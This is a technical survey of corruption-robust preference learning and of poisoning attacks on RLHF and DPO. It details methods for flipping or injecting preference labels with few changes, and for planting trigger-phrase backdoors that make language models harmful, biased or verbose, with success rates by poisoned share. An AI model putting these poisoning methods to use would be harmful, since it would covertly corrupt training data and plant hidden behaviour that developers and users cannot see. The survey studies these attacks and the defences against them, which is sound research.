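*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal, Nika and colleagues, considers a stronger adversary, who can rewrite an ε-fraction of the comparisons entirely. Each comparison is between two trajectories of H steps, and both rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The general algorithm has five steps:

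1. Split the comparisons into one part for estimating the reward and another for planning.
2. Rescale the feature differences, using a robust estimate of their spread, and filter out outliers. The next step can cope with false labels but not with false features.
3. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. Keep the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the current reward makes most probable, refit the reward to those, and repeat until the fit improves by less than ε².
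4. Form a confidence set of all rewards that fit nearly as well. The allowance is about 6εH√d in average log-likelihood, plus an amount for chance that shrinks with more data.
5. Find the reward in this set for which the best policy has the smallest lead over a reference policy. Return a policy that is nearly the best for that reward, using a planner that tolerates false trajectories, such as robust value iteration.

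Trimming discards the less probable labels, whether or not they are false. If an adversary switches 200 of the 10,000 labels from A to B, A's share falls from the true 73.0% to 71.0%, and trimming 200 votes for B brings it back up to 72.4%. If the adversary switches 200 labels from B to A instead, A's share rises to 75.0%, and trimming again discards 200 votes for B, which moves the share further from the truth, to 76.5%. In both cases the error stays roughly proportional to ε, which is all the guarantee requires.

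If the data cover every feature direction, the algorithm can skip the confidence set and plan with the fitted reward. The loss from corruption is then on the order of ε × exp(√log(1/ε)), which Mandal and colleagues write as ε^(1−o(1)) because it becomes nearly linear as ε approaches zero. At 2% contamination this expression is 0.14, no better than √ε. At 0.01% it is 0.002, compared with 0.01 for √ε.

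If the data cover only a comparator policy, with a finite relative condition number, the rate worsens to ε^(1/4), which is 0.38 when ε is 2%. The search in step 5 requires the slope of the best policy's value with respect to the reward, but robust value iteration returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. The algorithm estimates the slope by planning for many slightly different rewards, which enlarges the error.

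Mandal and colleagues recover a rate of √ε if the "generalized coverage ratio" is also bounded. This ratio measures how well the data cover the comparator's average features. They use a new planner that also returns its policy's average features. Because rewards are linear, these averages are the missing slope. The number of planning runs also falls from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε.

The bound for full coverage contains a factor of e^(2L), where L is an upper bound on the size of the features. The factor is about 400 when L is 3. An earlier version of the paper omitted it, and Zhou, Wu and Orabona traced the omission to a reversed inequality. The July 2026 version includes the factor.

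### A chi-squared term in place of a confidence set

DPO needs coverage of every policy because its KL penalty grows too slowly to offset errors in the reward. Let C be 1 plus the learned policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference policy's answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the error in the learned policy's value to e√C. Now subtract a penalty of βC. For every C,

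e√C ≤ βC + e²/(4β)

so after the penalty no policy can look better than it is by more than e²/(4β), however far it is from the data. A comparator with coefficient C* loses βC* to the penalty and at most e√C* to the error. With the best choice of β, the learner's total loss is at most 2e√C*, and the coverage of other policies doesn't matter.

A KL penalty cannot give the same protection, because KL divergence grows much more slowly than the possible error. If a policy always gives an answer whose reference probability is one in 10,000, the possible error is 100e and the KL divergence is 9.2. If that probability is one in a million, the possible error is 1,000e, but the KL divergence is only 13.8.

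Zhou and colleagues build this kind of pessimism into Square χPO, which changes DPO in two ways. First, it infers an answer's reward from u + log u, where u = π/π₀, as the earlier method χPO did, while DPO uses only log u. The extra u comes from the chi-squared penalty. Second, Square χPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the label and its predicted probability.

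The first change sharply limits the influence of false rewards, but it limits the influence of true rewards in the same way. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, DPO can make the favoured answer about 22,000 times likelier relative to the other. Under Square χPO, if the other answer keeps its reference probability, the favoured one becomes only 8.8 times likelier. If an attacker doubles the gap, these figures rise to 485 million and 18.

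The second change limits the effect of corrupted labels on the fit. Under Huber contamination of the labels, the average squared error of the predicted preferences is at most of order ε, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Converting preferences back into rewards between 0 and R costs a factor of e^(2R), so the loss due to corruption is of order

e^(2R) × √(εC*)

This holds for policies that are not log-linear, as long as the class contains the ideal regularised policy and the rewards its policies imply are bounded. However, the best β in the argument above depends on the comparator's coverage and on the error e, which depends on ε, so a trainer who doesn't know these values has to guess β.

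Zhou and colleagues believe that the rate could improve from √ε to ε. A likely reason is that the adversary in this model, unlike the one in Zhou, Wu and Orabona, can't concentrate false labels on rare comparisons. The present bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, perfect coverage and a hidden constant of 1, it is 1.04 at 2% contamination, which is more than any policy could lose.

Some preferences can't be represented by any reward, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhou and colleagues extend their method to such cases, but single-policy coverage is not enough for any learner there.

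### Several players with their own preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends the trimmed-likelihood approach to n players, each with a separate reward. Every record compares two joint trajectories and holds one label per player, and the adversary can rewrite an ε-fraction of the records. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The loss is the sum of what each player could still gain by deviating.

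The algorithm first fits each player's reward. For each joint policy, it then makes a high estimate of what each player could earn by deviating and a low estimate of what that player earns by complying. It returns the policy with the smallest gap between these estimates, summed across players. The data have to cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single player, because a profitable deviation could otherwise go unnoticed.

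With that coverage, corruption adds a term on the order of n√ε to the bound. With full coverage, the term is on the order of n × ε^(1−o(1)). The dependence on ε is the same as for one player in both cases. The bound for full coverage also has a factor of e^H, which is about 22,000 when H is ten steps.

Checking every joint policy is impractical, so the paper also offers a faster method that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players may follow a shared random signal, and none of them gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The method keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

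### Losses that more data cannot remove

The last column of the table gives the loss that remains with unlimited comparisons, omitting constants and logarithms. For the paper by Mandal and colleagues and the multi-agent paper, it shows only how the loss depends on ε and the number of players.

| Method | What may change | Coverage required | What the learner must know | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
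| Corrected DPO loss (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Random labels, at rate p | Every feature direction | p | None |
| RLHF without pessimism (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | A fraction ε of labels, chosen after reading the data | Every feature direction, at least ξ | Nothing about ε | ε/(γξ) |
| RLHF with pessimism (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | The same | The comparator, with condition number κ | ε | √(dκε)/γ |
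| DPO (Zhou, Wu and Orabona) | The same | Every policy in the class, with condition number at most κ | Nothing about ε | B√(κε)/γ, where B limits the policy's parameters |
| Square χPO | Each label, with probability ε | The comparator, with coefficient C* | A suitable β | e^(2R)√(εC*) |
| Trimmed likelihood (Mandal and colleagues) | A fraction ε of whole comparisons | Every feature direction | ε | ε^(1−o(1)) |
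| The same | The same | The comparator, by condition number | ε | ε^(1/4) |
| The same, with the new planner | The same | The comparator, by condition number and coverage ratio | ε | √ε |
| Multi-agent method | A fraction ε of whole records | Every feature direction | ε | n × ε^(1−o(1)) |
| The same | The same | An equilibrium and all single-player deviations | ε | n√ε |

More data can eliminate the loss only when labels are flipped at random at a known rate. When an adversary chooses the labels, some loss is unavoidable. Zhou, Wu and Orabona point out that the lower bound of order dε for numeric rewards also applies to comparisons, because comparisons are at least as hard to learn from. With full coverage, their own upper bound at best matches this lower bound up to a factor of 1/γ. With partial coverage, nobody knows whether an algorithm could improve on √ε.

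### The distance from real language models

Chowdhury and colleagues explain that a log-linear policy corresponds to a language model in which training changes only the last layer and the earlier layers supply fixed features. Preference training usually changes the earlier layers too, so the features change. Even when only the last layer is trained, the match is imperfect, because the theorems require the probability of a whole answer to be log-linear and the last layer makes only the probability of each next token log-linear.

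Chowdhury and colleagues also give an error bound for neural networks, but it includes a term for the network's curvature that never vanishes, even when every label is true. The guarantee for Square χPO covers neural networks in principle, but its sampling error is of order √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of comparisons. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, a simple count gives a log|Π| of about 78 billion, so the bound would require more than 78 billion comparisons. Counting similar policies as one could reduce this number.

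The other methods are difficult to extend beyond linear rewards. The multi-agent paper reports that robust likelihood methods exist only for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. For their partial-coverage algorithms, Mandal and colleagues assume that the best achievable value is a convex function of the reward's parameters, an assumption that can fail when the reward is a neural network. They tested their method only in a simulated grid world and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

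## How many flipped preferences it takes to change a policy

The guarantees in the last section limit how much a given share of false labels can harm a learner. An attacker usually has the reverse problem of finding the fewest false labels that will produce a particular policy. For DPO with a single prompt, a short formula gives this number.

### One prompt and two answers

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and a share q of them prefer A. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy predicts that preference with probability q. In terms of the policy itself, this means

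odds of A to B = reference odds × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives the general version for any number of answers. It also shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

If 80 people prefer A, an attacker who flips 40 of their labels lowers q from 0.8 to 0.4. The effect on the policy depends on β and on the reference policy:

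| Reference odds of A to B | β | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.1 | over 99.99% | 1.7% |
| 10 to 1 | 1 | 98% | 87% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.1 | over 99.99% | 15% |

With an even reference policy, B leads after the attack at any β, because a number below 1 stays below 1 when raised to a positive power. The penalty changes the size of the harm but not which answer the labels favour. In the third row, A keeps its lead only because the reference policy already gave it a higher probability and β is large enough for that to outweigh the poisoned labels.

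The next table gives the number of flips needed to put B ahead, starting from the same 80 labels for A.

| Reference odds of A to B | Flips at β = 1 | Flips at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71 | 36 |
| 1 to 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 to 10 | 0 | 25 |

If the reference policy favors the better answer, a heavy penalty means the attacker must flip many more labels. If it favors the worse answer, the same penalty pushes the trained policy toward the answer the attacker wants. In the last row, B is the more likely answer at β = 1 even with no flipped labels.

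### Comparisons with only one label

Preference datasets often have a single label for each pair of answers, so q is either 1 or 0. The ratio q/(1 − q), and with it the optimal policy's odds of giving A, is then infinite or zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens whatever β is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference is certain only if the reward gap is infinite, and no finite penalty can offset an infinite gap. One flipped label therefore moves the optimal policy from always giving A to never giving A, even if the reference odds were a million to one in A's favour.

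A few labels are not much safer than one. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time, and DPO will again raise the odds of A without limit.

Real training stops before the odds become infinite, so β still has some influence. If training stops when the policy predicts the recorded label with probability 0.95, the odds have changed by a factor of 19 at β = 1 and about 6 trillion at β = 0.1.

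In RLHF, trainers usually regularise the reward model, so it underfits labels that look certain and gives them a finite reward gap, which the KL penalty can outweigh. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by leaving out the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces log(q/(1 − q)) in the objective with q itself, which never exceeds 1. For two answers the optimum becomes

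odds of A to B = reference odds × exp((q − ½)/β)

Under IPO, if the reference policy favors response A over B by 10 to 1 and a single flipped label prefers B, A keeps a probability of 86% at β = 1 but only 6% at β = 0.1. The penalty is effective again, but when it is light, one false label can still reverse the policy's preference. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compared IPO with DPO on small bandit problems, and the results supported its analysis of overfitting.

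### Flips as fixed steps

A single label has less influence in a model that shares parameters across many prompts, because other comparisons also affect those parameters. The simplest such model is the log-linear policy, where each flip shifts the DPO gradient by the fixed vector βv described earlier. Here v is the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's features.

Yang and colleagues, who derived this identity, use it to treat the attack as a problem of choosing which labels to flip. The attacker picks a target policy and computes g, the gradient of the clean loss at that target. Training on the poisoned data produces exactly the target if the gradient shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g. Finding the smallest set of flips that does this is NP-hard in general, and for many targets no such set exists.

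One flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β makes each flip weaker, so that an attacker may need more of them to cancel a given g. But g is itself a gradient of the DPO loss, and so it also depends on β. Let Δ be the target's parameters minus the reference policy's, and λ the weight of the small extra penalty on the distance between them. Writing out g gives

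‖g‖ / (2β) = ½ ‖ Σ σ(−β vᵢ·Δ) vᵢ − (λ/β)Δ ‖

The β that multiplied every flip has cancelled. β still appears inside σ and in the denominator under λ, and these two occurrences have opposite effects.

The two-answer example shows the first effect. Set λ to zero, give A and B opposite feature vectors of length 1, and start from an even reference policy. The bound is then exactly the number of flips required, apart from rounding:

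| Target probability of A | Flips at β = 1 | Flips at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 31 |
| 1% | 79 | 41 |

A smaller β reduces the number of flips an attacker needs, as the first formula also implied. As β approaches zero, the number needed to reach any fixed target approaches 30, which is just enough to make the labels even. Beyond that point, a tiny imbalance in the labels is enough to move the policy to any such target.

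The λ term adds up to λ‖Δ‖/(2β) flips, which grows as β shrinks. The remark about smaller β is therefore right when this penalty is the main thing keeping the policy from changing. When λ is small, as it usually is relative to a large dataset, the more conservative learner is harder to move to a fixed target.

### Ruling out an attack

The lower bound assumes that every flip pushes in the same direction. Usually they don't. Ten shifts of equal length at right angles to each other add up to only about three times the length of one. Yang and colleagues use this to certify that no set of K flips can reach a target. Let B be the length of the largest shift, and let μ be the coherence of the dataset, meaning the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. No K flips can produce the target exactly if

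‖g‖² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

When a target's g is five times as long as the largest shift and all the shifts are at right angles to one another, the certificate rules out any attack with fewer than 25 flips. With a coherence of 0.263, it rules out only attacks with fewer than 9 flips, and with a coherence of 0.807, only those with fewer than 6. Both coherence values come from real preference data that Yang and colleagues used. A second certificate replaces the right-hand side with K times the squared spectral norm of the matrix of shifts. The spectral norm measures how much the shifts can reinforce one another in any one direction.

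Each certificate covers only one target policy, so a trainer worried about harmful policies in general would need one for each. Computing g also requires the clean labels. If a dataset has many labels for the same pair of answers, its coherence is 1 and the certificate is no better than the simple lower bound.

Yang and colleagues tested two ways of finding the flips. One searches a lattice, a grid of whole-number combinations of the shifts, and penalises combinations that use many flips. The other, a greedy method, repeatedly flips the label whose shift lines up best with what remains of −g, then subtracts that shift. The greedy method provably finds the right flips when coherence is low enough. In one synthetic dataset of 200 comparisons, this guarantee covered attacks of up to three flips, though in practice the method still found most of the right labels in attacks well above that size.

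A test on real data used Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons. A small frozen language model converted each answer to features, and a log-linear policy was trained with β = 1. Seven of 50 comparisons were then chosen at random, and the result of flipping them became the target. The lattice search and the greedy method both found all 7, the first in 0.69 seconds and the second in about 0.0001 seconds.

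Yang and colleagues report that retraining on the poisoned labels moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one, while attacked policies were about 0.012 from their targets. The smaller distance is weak evidence of precision, because it hardly changed even when the lattice search missed most of the planted flips. With so few comparisons, different sets of flips can train nearly the same policy. The design also guarantees that a successful attack exists, so the test shows how easily an attacker can find one, but not how many flips it would take to reach a harmful target chosen in advance.

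The greedy method also had to find 10 planted flips among 401 comparisons. It did better on a subset with a coherence of 0.263 than on a random subset with a coherence of 0.807. High coherence therefore makes the exact flips harder to identify, although it also means that large shifts take fewer flips.

All of this assumes that the shifts are fixed. In a neural network, cancelling g at the target makes the target a point where training could stop, but doesn't ensure that training will reach it. If the reward model in RLHF is linear, a flip shifts its gradient by v alone. The penalty β matters only in the second phase, where it determines how large a reward error the attacker needs.

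### Fewer flips for the same reward

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) start from an attack that already works and look for one that has the same effect with fewer flipped labels. Their attacker is an annotator who can choose labels but cannot alter the prompts or answers.

A reward model that is linear in n features depends on the labels only through n totals, one for each feature. Each total adds up the differences in that feature between the two answers in each pair, weighted by the labels, so two sets of labels with the same totals train the same reward model. Suppose the only feature is length, and an attack flips 50 labels on pairs of answers that differ by 10 words. Flipping 5 labels on pairs that differ by 100 words changes the total by the same amount and trains the same reward model.

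In general, let the column vector ζ hold the change in each label's probability of favouring the first answer, and let Φ be the matrix of feature differences. The attacker minimises the total size of ζ, subject to two conditions:

- Φζ equals the value it has under the original attack.
- Every changed probability stays between 0 and 1.

This problem is convex, and if the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes, it becomes a linear programme that standard software can solve. It is far easier than the selection problem above because it allows fractional changes to labels, which the attacker rounds afterwards.

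With N comparisons and n features, the attacker's problem has N unknowns and only n equations, so the attacker has a lot of freedom when features are few relative to the data. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never lowers the minimum number of flips needed to reach a given target reward, as long as the richer features can express everything the old ones could. This protects against wholesale changes to the reward but does little for individual prompts, because when a model has enough features to treat every prompt separately, a single flipped label can decide the result for its prompt.

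On synthetic data with random features, the reduction in flipped labels appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Rounding introduced some error when each pair had only one label. With enough data, the resulting reward model differed from the intended one by about a tenth of the original attack's total effect.

Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips labels to make a language model write longer answers. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets. They trained three models with DPO at β = 0.1, updating the whole network even though the theory assumes fixed features. The table gives the average increase in answer length over a model trained on clean labels.

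| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
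| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, the method didn't reduce the number of flips at all. The attack with fewer flips also lost some of its effect on HH-RLHF, and in the last row it lost half. The comparison doesn't show whether dropping 30% of the original flips at random would have worked just as well.

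When the whole network trains, the theoretical minimum number of flipped preferences can fall further, because in the worst case for the trainer the n equations reduce to one. But several rewards may then fit the poisoned labels equally well, so the attacker can't be sure that training will produce the intended one.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who adds comparisons has to outweigh all the honest labels, but can choose which answers to compare. Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can write a pair of answers with any difference in features, and they show that many copies of one well-chosen comparison are enough.

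More than one copy is usually necessary because each has a limited pull. If the target reward puts a gap of x between the two invented answers, one copy pulls the fit towards the target with a strength of

x / (1 + exp(x))

This is at most 0.278, reached when x is about 1.28. With a larger gap, the target reward already fits the label so well that the comparison adds little. The attacker needs enough copies to match the opposing pull of the clean data, which grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

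The two-answer example allows a direct comparison with flipping. These are the numbers of false labels that bring A down from 80 of 100 labels to a probability of about 40%, with an even reference policy and λ at zero:

| Attack | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip labels from A to B | 40 | 31 |
| Add labels for B on the same two answers | 100 | 63 |
| Add copies of a designed comparison | 59 | 5 |

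At β = 1, the designed answers have to differ from each other nearly three times as much as A and B do, and at β = 0.1, about 20 times as much. An attacker may be unable to write such answers, especially if the model limits the size of its features. If the attacker can write them, a light penalty gives very little protection, because the attacker needs only a small error in the reward.

For RLHF with a KL penalty, Nika and colleagues give an upper bound on how many comparisons an attacker needs. The bound includes a term that grows with the square of the penalty weight β and with the square of the target policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. That many comparisons are enough, but an attacker might succeed with fewer.

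For DPO they also have a lower bound. When the attacker writes the whole dataset, the two bounds match, and the number of comparisons is about

λ × (distance from target to reference, in parameters)² / 0.278

if the attacker has to hit the target exactly. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, that is about 360. There is no β in this formula, because an attacker who can choose any feature difference simply makes it larger to compensate for a small β. Only the extra penalty λ resists the attack.

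Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. Their theorem compares a lower bound on the number of false comparisons needed to poison DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, and the ratio grows with distance. But the lower bound subtracts the number of clean comparisons, so it is often below zero. With 10,000 clean comparisons and λ = 1, it is uninformative until the distance exceeds about 53. If rewards and policies use the same features and β is 0.1, the theorem guarantees that poisoning DPO takes more false comparisons than poisoning RLHF only beyond a distance of about 2,000, which is far outside any realistic policy. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test whether the pattern holds at smaller distances.

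This conclusion seems to contradict Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who consider DPO the more fragile method. The difference comes mostly from the extra penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study DPO without one and compare it with RLHF whose reward model is regularised. Nika and colleagues give both methods a penalty of the same weight λ, but for RLHF it applies to the reward's parameters. With shared features, those need to move only β times as far as the policy's parameters do in DPO. At β = 0.1, the same λ therefore requires up to 100 times as many additional flipped preferences to attack DPO as to attack RLHF. DPO without the extra penalty has none of this advantage.

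## Poisoning experiments on language models

The counts in the last section assume a single prompt or fixed features. Since 2023, researchers have also poisoned the training data of whole language models and measured how the trained models behave. Most of these experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and those described here all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

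### Why attackers use triggers

Many of the attacks plant a backdoor, as in the robot experiments. The attacker adds a chosen word or phrase, the trigger, to some prompts and falsifies the labels on those prompts only.

Suppose an annotator controls 500 of 10,000 comparisons. If the annotator spreads 500 false labels evenly over all subjects, honest labels outnumber them 19 to 1 on each. If the annotator instead puts the same odd phrase into all 500 prompts, and nobody else uses it, every label on a prompt with that phrase is false. In the ε/p calculation, p has fallen to ε, so the annotator controls the whole estimate.

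Ordinary tests miss the change, as they do with the robots. A language model's backdoor is easier to use than a robot's, since anyone who can type a prompt can include the trigger. But to plant the backdoor, the attacker has to write prompts as well as rank answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, note that the same annotator could do both for one large public dataset, and suggest giving the two jobs to different people.

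### A poisoned reward model with a safe policy

Rando and Tramèr used that dataset, in which Anthropic's annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added a trigger to a random share of the 42,500 or so prompts and reversed the labels on those prompts. They then trained reward models and measured how often each gave the safer answer the higher reward. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

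| Share of data poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger lowers the reward model's accuracy from 73% to 27%. Since 27% is 100% minus 73%, the trigger reverses the model's preferences almost completely. Accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't fall.

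Rando and Tramèr trained the chat models against the poisoned reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online algorithm for RLHF. The backdoor appeared in the chat models only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share needed to mislead the reward model.

The KL penalty may explain part of this gap, but the main experiments can't show how much because they don't compare attacks at different values of β. Rando and Tramèr adjusted the penalty to stop the models from writing broken text. The gap may also exist because the attacker writes prompts but not the answers that PPO rewards. The model has to produce harmful answers itself before PPO can reinforce them, and at 0.5% only 212 training prompts carry the trigger. Training for two passes over the prompts made an attack with 3% poisoning succeed, though it was still weaker than a single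 pass at 5%.

The reference policy had also seen harmful answers to triggered prompts, because Rando and Tramèr had, for simplicity, fine-tuned it on the preferred answers from the poisoned dataset. They report that the attack also works with a clean reference policy. Fine-tuning on the poisoned answers without reinforcement learning did not produce a backdoor that worked on new subjects.

### Attacks that affect ordinary prompts

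An annotator who can only rank answers can't insert a trigger. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied how such an annotator could make a model write longer answers, which cost users more. From the comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, they kept those where a clean reward model gave the two answers similar safety scores, then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length. In total, they flipped 5% of a dataset of safety comparisons.

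| Labels used to train LLaMA 7B | Average answer, in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped, at random among suitable comparisons | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by safety and length | 85.6 | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped, chosen by length alone | 116.1 | 16.7% |

The clean reward model scored the longer of two answers higher 42% of the time, and the poisoned reward model did so 50% of the time. The attack only removed the reward model's bias toward shorter answers, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. Honest safety labels give little information about length, so few of them counteracted the attack.

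The KL penalty does little to prevent attacks that favour longer answers, because any fluent model can already write them. It is not much more effective against some rarer habits. In another test, Wang and colleagues flipped labels to favour exclamation marks, which then appeared in 76% of answers, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on clean labels. If the reference policy used them equally rarely, this change adds about 2.6 nats of KL divergence.

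Another experiment used a common question word as a trigger. When the prompt contained the word, 70% of answers were longer than the clean model's, compared with 54% when it did not. A common word makes a poor trigger because it also appears in many prompts with honest labels, which dilute the effect of the false labels.

An attacker can also concentrate false labels without a trigger. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who chooses particular outcomes to promote or demote. A simple version of the attack flips the labels of comparisons whose outcomes most resemble the chosen ones, where each flip has more influence. For a LLaMA 7B reward model trained on safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of labels succeeded almost every time. The attack also had a significant effect on policies trained against the reward model. In other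 settings, including simulated robots, video games and recommendations, attacks often needed to flip between 1% and 10% of labels.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who add comparisons to make a model praise or criticise a company, charity or social group. The added comparisons equalled 1% of the original data in one dataset and 4.6% in another. The policy learned by best-of-N sampling. It wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the policy learned to imitate the picks.

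After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In ten of them, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers expressed the attacker's view even when the prompt was unrelated to the subject, which would make the attack easy to notice. Negative views were harder to plant than positive ones.

Best-of-N sampling limits how far the policy can move, even without a KL penalty. Each pick is one of 32 samples, so if the policy imitates the picks exactly, no answer can become more than 32 times as likely in one round. But each round starts from the previous round's model, so the limit over three rounds is 32³, or about 33,000 times.

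The attack's success depended heavily on how often the starting policy already mentioned the target. The attack succeeded whenever more than 5.3% of the policy's answers mentioned the target with the intended sentiment. At that rate, 32 samples include at least one such answer about 82% of the time, so the poisoned reward model usually has one to pick. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model needs a target that the clean policy already mentions about that often. This is an extrapolation, because every starting policy in their experiments had also been fine-tuned on poisoned answers.

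A clean reward model can limit a poisoned policy in the same way. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to rank the poisoned models' answers, it seldom picked an answer that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. They therefore suggest using data from different sources for the two stages.

### What a heavier penalty changes

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on β in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* They used the same data as Rando and Tramèr but trained with DPO. With 4% or 5% of the data poisoned, a smaller β made Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts more harmful, so a larger β gives some protection.

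Most of their experiments set β to 0.1 and varied which comparisons the attacker poisoned. The best attack first trains a model on clean data, then adds the trigger to the comparisons whose labels that model has learned most firmly and flips them. The table gives the harm that the trigger adds after five epochs, as judged by a reward model trained on clean data:

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 5%, random |
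|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 6.27 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough to compromise DPO, while PPO requires about 4%. At 0.5%, poisoning selected comparisons clearly did harm, while poisoning random ones did almost none. But by this measure, the selected 0.5% did less harm than a random 5% in all three models, although GPT-4's ratings showed it doing slightly more on Llama 2. The best comparisons to poison differ between models. Mistral and Gemma had 22% of their top comparisons in common, and Llama 2 had almost none in common with either, so an attacker would need a good substitute for the victim's model to select them.

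When the poisoned examples were chosen at random, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable, which gives little support to either side of the theoretical dispute over which is more fragile. How the examples are chosen seems to matter more for DPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations, their reward models did little worse than when they poisoned random ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model makes such attacks less effective.

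Without a trigger, the attacker needed far more data. Even when selecting which comparisons to flip, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the model generally harmful, which had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. This is consistent with the example of the annotator with 500 labels.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared five training methods on Llama 2 7B under one triggered attack. Helpfulness and harmlessness fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, its bounded alternative. That fits the theory of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, although the IPO model's answers to ordinary prompts also changed more. The corrected DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes that labels are flipped at random, only reduced the drop to 28.6 points. With SimPO, which has no reference policy, the drop was 27.6 points. The reference policy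 therefore gave DPO no visible advantage here, though a test on one model can't separate its effect from those of the methods' other differences.

### One attack on 22 models

In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues applied two triggered attacks to 22 models trained with DPO. They kept poisoned data out of the stage that produces the reference policy, so any change in behaviour had to come from the preference data.

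One attack poisoned 3% of the data by rewriting preferred answers to mention a company or a political subject. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b. The other attack poisoned 5% of the data and only added the trigger and swapped labels. It lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points but honesty by less than 12. Without the trigger, behaviour usually stayed within about 2 points of a clean model's, with Llama-2-13b as the main exception.

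Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. The choice of trigger mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Llama-3-8b mentioned the target company in 6% more answers with one trigger and in 97% more with another, so a model that resists one trigger may still be vulnerable to another. Phrases that didn't fit their context tended to work best, as one would expect if clean prompts never contain them.

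Fu and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of mentions. For Llama-3-8b and the same company, it is

log(frequency) = 143.37 × (poisoned share) − 7.41

They take this as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter a model. According to the formula, however, the effect is tiny at first and then grows quickly: poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, while poisoning 3% raises it to 4.5%.

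Removing a known trigger from prompts may not remove the backdoor. In another test, half the poisoned prompts gave one year as the current date and half gave the next year, while clean prompts gave earlier years. The models also became unhelpful when the prompt gave later years that had never appeared in training.

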